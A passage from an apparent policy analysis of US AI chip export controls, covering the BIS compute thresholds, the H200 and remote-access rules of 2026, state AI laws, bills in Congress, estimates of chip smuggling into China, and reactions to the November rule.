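If "advanced" means close to the best models of the day, the rule's purpose is defined relative to the frontier. A model that counts as advanced in 2026 will be ordinary in 2028, and officials did not say which abilities would make a model dangerous. Johnson connects the rule with growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, which is plausible after the events of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the rule in an effort, under way since 2022, to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models. The law firm thinks this effort targets both civilian and military uses because both affect the contest between the US and China.

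The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gave the less ambitious goal of stopping companies from using rented computers to get around existing restrictions. The agency also said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate business.

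The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights. By then the Commerce Department had used another method to control particular models, ordering Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before giving foreigners access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented for a requirement to cover every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

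Officials issued that order because they were worried about what a model could do, so it applied to Canadians as well as Chinese. The chip rules, by contrast, depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters and whether its chips might reach China.

| Statement | Dangers named | Stated aim | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Loss of American technology leadership | Largest possible lead | Frontier-relative |
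| Rule of October 2022 | Better weapons and military planning; surveillance | Restrict China's computing for these uses | Fixed-capability in form, but with no level set |
| Rule of October 2023 | The same, and China surpassing US forces | Prevent or limit the uses; keep American leadership | Both |
| Rule of December 2024 | Weapons made by non-experts; cyberattacks; surveillance | Hinder China's chip industry; restrict memory | Both |
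| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced AI in malicious hands | Give access only to buyers who accept security measures | Fixed-capability, with commercial aims |
| Lutnick, July 2025 | None | Sell only the fourth-best chip; keep China dependent | Frontier-relative, with commercial aims |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Computing in China exceeding America's | Technological superiority; American customers first | Frontier-relative |
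| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Companies getting round the chip controls | Hinder the training of advanced models | Frontier-relative |

### Why officials named weapons and sought a lead

The law gave officials a reason to write about weapons. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS is supposed to control items that could help military programmes threatening the United States or its allies, spread weapons of mass destruction, or undermine American foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. In October 2022, BIS justified the chip controls by citing military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, which match the act's list almost exactly. In December 2024, it quoted the passages of the act it was relying on.

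International trade law gave them a similar reason, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules exempt certain measures that a country considers necessary for its essential security, but not measures to keep a competitor behind. Sullivan faced no such constraint in a speech and could say that he wanted a lead.

But the law didn't require officials to name specific dangers. The same act lets them restrict anything that would contribute significantly to another country's "military potential" in a way that harms American security, and a general lead in computing would fit that phrase. In a January 2026 rule issued under the act, BIS mentioned only superiority, leadership and supply. That rule relaxed a control, though, and officials may feel less need to describe a danger when allowing sales than when forbidding them.

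Officials may also have believed that a large enough lead would deny China the uses they feared. If a chip sold to any Chinese company might end up in a weapons laboratory, officials have to restrict sales to the whole country to keep chips out of the laboratory. A lead may also be enough to counter uses in which armed forces compete directly, such as radar and jamming, but it would not stop China from watching its own citizens.

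A lead also makes sense as a goal if nobody knows which capability will turn out to be dangerous. Sullivan has since said that, while in office, he took very seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a couple of years. An official who expected that in 2022 could not have listed precisely what the models would be able to do. Keeping China behind would at least have let the United States see any new danger first. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't specify when officials should stop extending the lead and start preparing for the danger.

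Differences among officials best explain what happened after 2024. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, with no new fact about the chip to explain the change. In November 2026, BIS announced that the rule on remote access had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes such rules itself. It gave no reason for saying so. The wording suggests that BIS did not want responsibility for the rule, though it could also be a courtesy to other departments.

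The Biden administration was divided as well, at least by the end. In December 2024, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", the same month that her department made its last big tightening of the controls on China. She thought export controls would only slow China down and that the United States would win by inventing faster. Sullivan wanted a lead too, but he thought holding China back was an important way to get one.

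These disagreements make it risky to talk about what "the United States" wants from its chip controls. A rule is a compromise among departments, which can support the same wording for different reasons. The Pentagon may care about jamming, the Commerce Department about Nvidia's sales, and the White House about a trade deal. They don't have to agree on how far behind China should be until Nvidia asks to sell a particular chip.

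### How Beijing reads the policy

China's government has never accepted that the controls are about particular weapons. The day after the October 2022 rule came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony". In December, China filed a complaint at the WTO, arguing that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to protect its own industry. The United States answered that the WTO was not the right place to judge national security questions. The following March, President Xi Jinping said that Western countries, led by the United States, were containing, encircling and suppressing China.

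American sources support the main point of this reading. Sullivan said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead, and BIS listed China's hope of leading the world in AI among the facts behind its first rule. *United States Announces Export Controls*, an account for international lawyers, describes the October 2022 rule as an attempt to prevent China from "using, manufacturing, and developing such chips". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington objected to China's progress as well as to its weapons.

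The word "containment" also suggests an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, and the evidence for that is weaker. The Biden administration restricted a small group of technologies while most trade continued, and Sullivan rejected a return to Cold War limits. But advanced computing is useful in almost every industry, and Sullivan had called it one of three "force multipliers". Even a narrow restriction could therefore do wide damage, and China had good reason to treat it as more than a limit on its military.

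Selling more chips did not make Beijing trust American motives. Lutnick's plan required China to accept becoming dependent on American chips, but he had announced that aim on television. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials had found his remarks about the fourth-best chip and addiction insulting. Regulators then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, partly by raising doubts about its security.

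Many Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. These orders suggest that they cared less about American motives than about Huawei's limited output. Officials in Beijing had to weigh faster AI progress in the short term against relying on the United States, which had changed its policy several times in four years.

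## Which goal the US rules serve and whether they can meet it

Whatever their goal, officials have to write chip controls as numerical limits, because an exporter needs to know whether a particular chip requires a licence. Those limits are better evidence of what a rule can achieve than officials' stated reasons. A limit that rises as American chips improve keeps a rival some distance behind the frontier. To keep a dangerous model out of reach, officials have to base the limit on the compute that model needs and lower it as better methods reduce that amount.

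### How the rules measure a chip

Most of the limits use total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length cancels most of that advantage. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

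TPP leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's TPP, but it moves data in and out of memory faster. A limit on TPP alone therefore hinders training more than it hinders running finished models.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for chips that reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was just above the first threshold at 4,992. Nvidia then sold China versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. A year later, BIS dropped the condition about links. It also began to measure TPP per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by buying many small, fast chips.

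The 4,800 threshold has not changed since, although chips have improved. Nvidia's B200 has about 36,000 TPP and Huawei's 910C has about 12,000, or 76 percent of an H100's, so the threshold matches neither the best chips nor China's own. It is too low by the test Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers, because China can make faster chips itself. It still has an effect because Huawei can't make enough of them. If officials refused every licence above 4,800, the chips China could buy freely would fall further behind the best ones each year, which suits the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. The threshold does little to keep a fixed capability out of reach, because it doesn't limit how many slower chips a buyer may own.

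### The ceiling for the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second threshold, at 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Only chips below both figures qualify for the easier case-by-case review. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has about 20,900 TPP, so officials seem to have set the threshold just above chips already on the market. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one to qualify.

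This ceiling tracks the frontier only as it stood on one date. It is 4.4 times the 2022 threshold, an increase of about 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.8-fold yearly rise in the supercomputer limits of the 1990s. It is also 75 percent above the 910C, so it doesn't track the rival's chips. If officials leave it unchanged, Chinese buyers will fall further behind as Nvidia's chips improve. Raising it whenever an American chip becomes second-best would make it a lag rule.

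The rules limit shipments of a chip to China to half the number that American customers have received, so the limit rises as Americans buy more. To fill the reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped more than 4 million to American customers. The limit also stops rising once Americans stop buying the H200. But it applies to each chip separately, so it can't hold the two countries' total compute at any particular ratio.

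The rule eases exports only to users in China, a limit that fits neither goal well. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data center in another country still faces a presumption of denial, although it could train the same model in either place.

### The limit on model weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the only general limit on models themselves. It required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

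This limit came the closest of all the federal limits to a fixed-capability rule, because it was based on a model's training compute rather than a generation of chips. But it would have needed regular revision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model a year later with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and export the weights without a licence.

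### Twelve million TPP

The November 2026 rule that formally rescinded the control on weights introduced a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, above which a licence requirement applies for data centers serving companies from China and other embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, officials add up the computing power of data centers if a network makes them work as one. The Diffusion Rule had also counted chips by total TPP. According to JD Supra, which publishes analyses by law firms, one licence exception required exporters to notify BIS of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

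Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. A well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the chips can do

760 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 took. The same chips could train V3 in a little over four months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. So for now, the limit keeps a Chinese tenant far from being able to train a frontier model at any one site.

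The next table shows how much compute, using 2026 methods, the same 90-day run will be worth in later years.

| Years from now | If requirements fall threefold a year | If they fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |

At the slower rate, 760 chips can do after four years what takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the limit as strict as it is now, BIS would have to cut it to about 148,000 TPP by then, the equivalent of about nine H100s.

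This isn't a problem for an official who only wants to keep China behind. If the largest American data centers keep doubling in size every seven months, they will be more than 100 times as large in four years, and 760 chips will be a far smaller share of such a data center. A fixed limit on the number of chips therefore gets stricter every year as a way to keep a rival behind, even though it gets looser as a way to keep a capability out of reach.

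The limit does even less to stop people running models that already exist. About thirteen H100s can run one of the best downloadable models, so 760 could run 58 copies. Exceeding the limit is also not banned but requires a licence, which officials may grant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show people, because officials consider them less of a threat. But the same chips can later be used to train a language model, so officials trying to block a dangerous model would have to check that nobody had switched.

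### What a fixed-capability policy would need

Federal rules lack most of what it would take to keep a capability out of reach.

| Requirement | Federal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A named capability, with an estimate of the compute it takes | Rules name dangerous uses but set no level |
| A limit on American developers' own training | None |
| Coverage of all countries | Partial; many allies need no licence |
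| An inventory of installed chips | None; some exporters have to report sales |
| Limits on publishing weights | None |
| A limit that falls as methods improve | None |
| Limits on research into better training methods | None |

BIS has widened its rules and now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that sellers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. An official worried about Chinese progress might accept this, since American authorities could shut the site down. The gap matters more to someone trying to prevent a particular model from existing anywhere.

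These rules are far from a worldwide cap. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, whoever owned it. The November limit is 47 times as high and applies only to computing power for companies from certain countries.

### State laws and bills in Congress

State laws cover the leading American developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

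California's law also defines dangers more precisely than the chip rules do. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and partly by cause, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But it only requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents, and they may still train a model of any size. The law's compute threshold will also become less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, in two years a developer will be able to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using a ninth of the compute, and may fall outside the law. California has asked its technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, which would help if legislators adopted them.

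Three proposals in Congress would go further. None of them was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed |
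| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a fixed-capability policy, since it names what nobody may build and applies to the leader. An American law can't bind a Chinese company training models in China, so the act would need an international agreement or very effective chip controls alongside it. The MONITOR Act would apply when a model is released. That timing works against misuse, because a regulator could test a model before criminals got hold of it, but it is too late if the danger is that a company loses control of a model it uses internally.

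The SAFE AI Act could slow the leader as well as regulate what it sells, but according to Transformer, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if it falls threefold a year, and more than thirtyfold if it falls tenfold a year. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong AI legislation more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

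Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), would further the goal of keeping China behind by letting BIS directly control access to chips over the internet. The November rule controls such access only through the export or transfer of the chips. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, say the bill has passed the House and expect it or something similar to move forward.

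### How many chips reach Chinese companies

Legal sales of H200s have so far made very little difference. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since Washington agreed to the sales in December 2025. That is 2 percent of the reported orders. The sales would make a large difference if Nvidia delivered the rest.

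Smuggling and renting matter far more. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide a third of the compute inside the country. If both are right, Chinese companies rent somewhat less compute abroad than they smuggle in.

The Singaporean company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if all 50,000 went to China, they would be a small part of the total. Grunewald also cites a report in The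 Information, based on accounts from two people, that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China.

Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a typical price for an AI server and far too high for an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

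Their total for restricted Nvidia chips in China, more than 1.5 gigawatts, is harder to check because it comes from a database that their company sells. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run nearly 1.1 million of them. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, but within Epoch's range. The 1.5-gigawatt total also probably includes most of another year's shipments.

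### Is ten to one within reach?

Nvidia was due to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If 78 percent went to American customers, in line with their share of new compute in the first half of the year, the United States would gain about 18 million. By this rough estimate, the United States would add ten times as much compute as China only if China gained no more than 1.8 million.

| Source of new compute for China in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
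|---|---|
| Allowance at 10 to 1 | 1,800,000 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 |
| H200s delivered under licence | 40,000 |
| Servers in the trade statistics, if they hold Blackwells | 500,000 |
| Left for other smuggling and new rentals abroad | 380,000 |

On these numbers, the target is achievable, but only by a small margin. If Nvidia had delivered all 2 million H200s that Chinese companies ordered, those chips alone would have put China over the allowance. The calculation leaves out chips from Google and Amazon, which would raise the allowance, and it treats uncertain estimates as exact.

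A leak of 100,000 H100s would barely affect the goal of keeping a rival behind, since it equals about half a percent of what the United States gains in a year. The same leak would be disastrous for a fixed cap, because 100,000 H100s are enough for 130 clusters at the November limit. Enforcement can therefore be good enough to keep a rival behind but far too weak to keep a capability out of reach.

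### Who checks

BIS depends heavily on the companies it regulates to vet their customers. The November rule applies when a seller has "knowledge" of how the buyer will use the chips, which in export law includes being aware that a use is highly likely. Exporters, chip factories and data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, much as exporters had to judge their buyers under the 1996 supercomputer rules. BIS has few people to check their findings. In 2025 CNAS reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

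Some checks need very few staff. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, when all of Thailand's data centers together had only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with that capacity would have had reason to ask where the servers were going.

BIS has also been slow to act against chips already in use. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that guidance from May 2026 let genuine data center operators keep using advanced chips until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the rules. The November rule ends this permission for large Chinese tenants. A data center that already serves them above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it risks losing access to American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's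 claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so companies may challenge them.

The threat of losing future supply may achieve more than inspections, because data center operators need new chips every few years. BIS has extended this threat to governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

Companies reacted within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of that business may return once lawyers work out what the rule allows.

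### Arguments over the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the rule makes its controls more consistent by bringing limits on remote use closer to the limits on shipping the same chips. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, called the plan good and overdue news. The bureau's argument is strong if the goal is to keep Chinese companies behind, because a company that can't buy 50,000 chips but can rent them in a neighboring country has lost very little. If rented chips add as much as a third to China's compute, cutting them off would raise the American advantage from a little over 6 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

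In *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, investor and analyst Michael Parekh argues that the Malaysian route was legal by design and that the US government had good reasons for choosing it. Malaysian data centers kept Chinese developers using American chips, while the chips themselves stayed outside China. The rule may now push those developers towards Huawei, although Huawei can't supply many more chips soon.

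A few days before the rule came out, Patel and colleagues supported some restrictions but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. Nvidia's halt in shipments gives that warning some weight, because it also affects Southeast Asian customers who have no Chinese tenants. American cloud companies are exempt from the new licence requirement in the five countries, so they may gain business that local companies lose. Governments in the region could reasonably see that as protectionism.

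The rule will probably change where Chinese companies do their work more than whether they do it. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models at home and run them overseas. They would then have to use their scarcest chips for training, which would help keep them behind. But they can afford alternatives. In an interview with Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Jing Yang of The Information discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on compute.

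ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* raises the question of whether chip exports are a distraction, and criticizes the Trump administration for doing almost nothing to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, without which Chinese factories could not make even the small numbers of chips they produce now. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use advanced factories abroad, but its main provisions do not address tool sales to China's own factories. Over ten years, those sales could matter more than rented chips.

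EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted alone. The threat is credible. According to ChinaTalk, the administration wound down an earlier restriction, the Affiliates Rule, after China escalated a dispute over rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. If Washington suspends the November rule under similar pressure, Chinese companies will be able to rent large numbers of the newest chips again.
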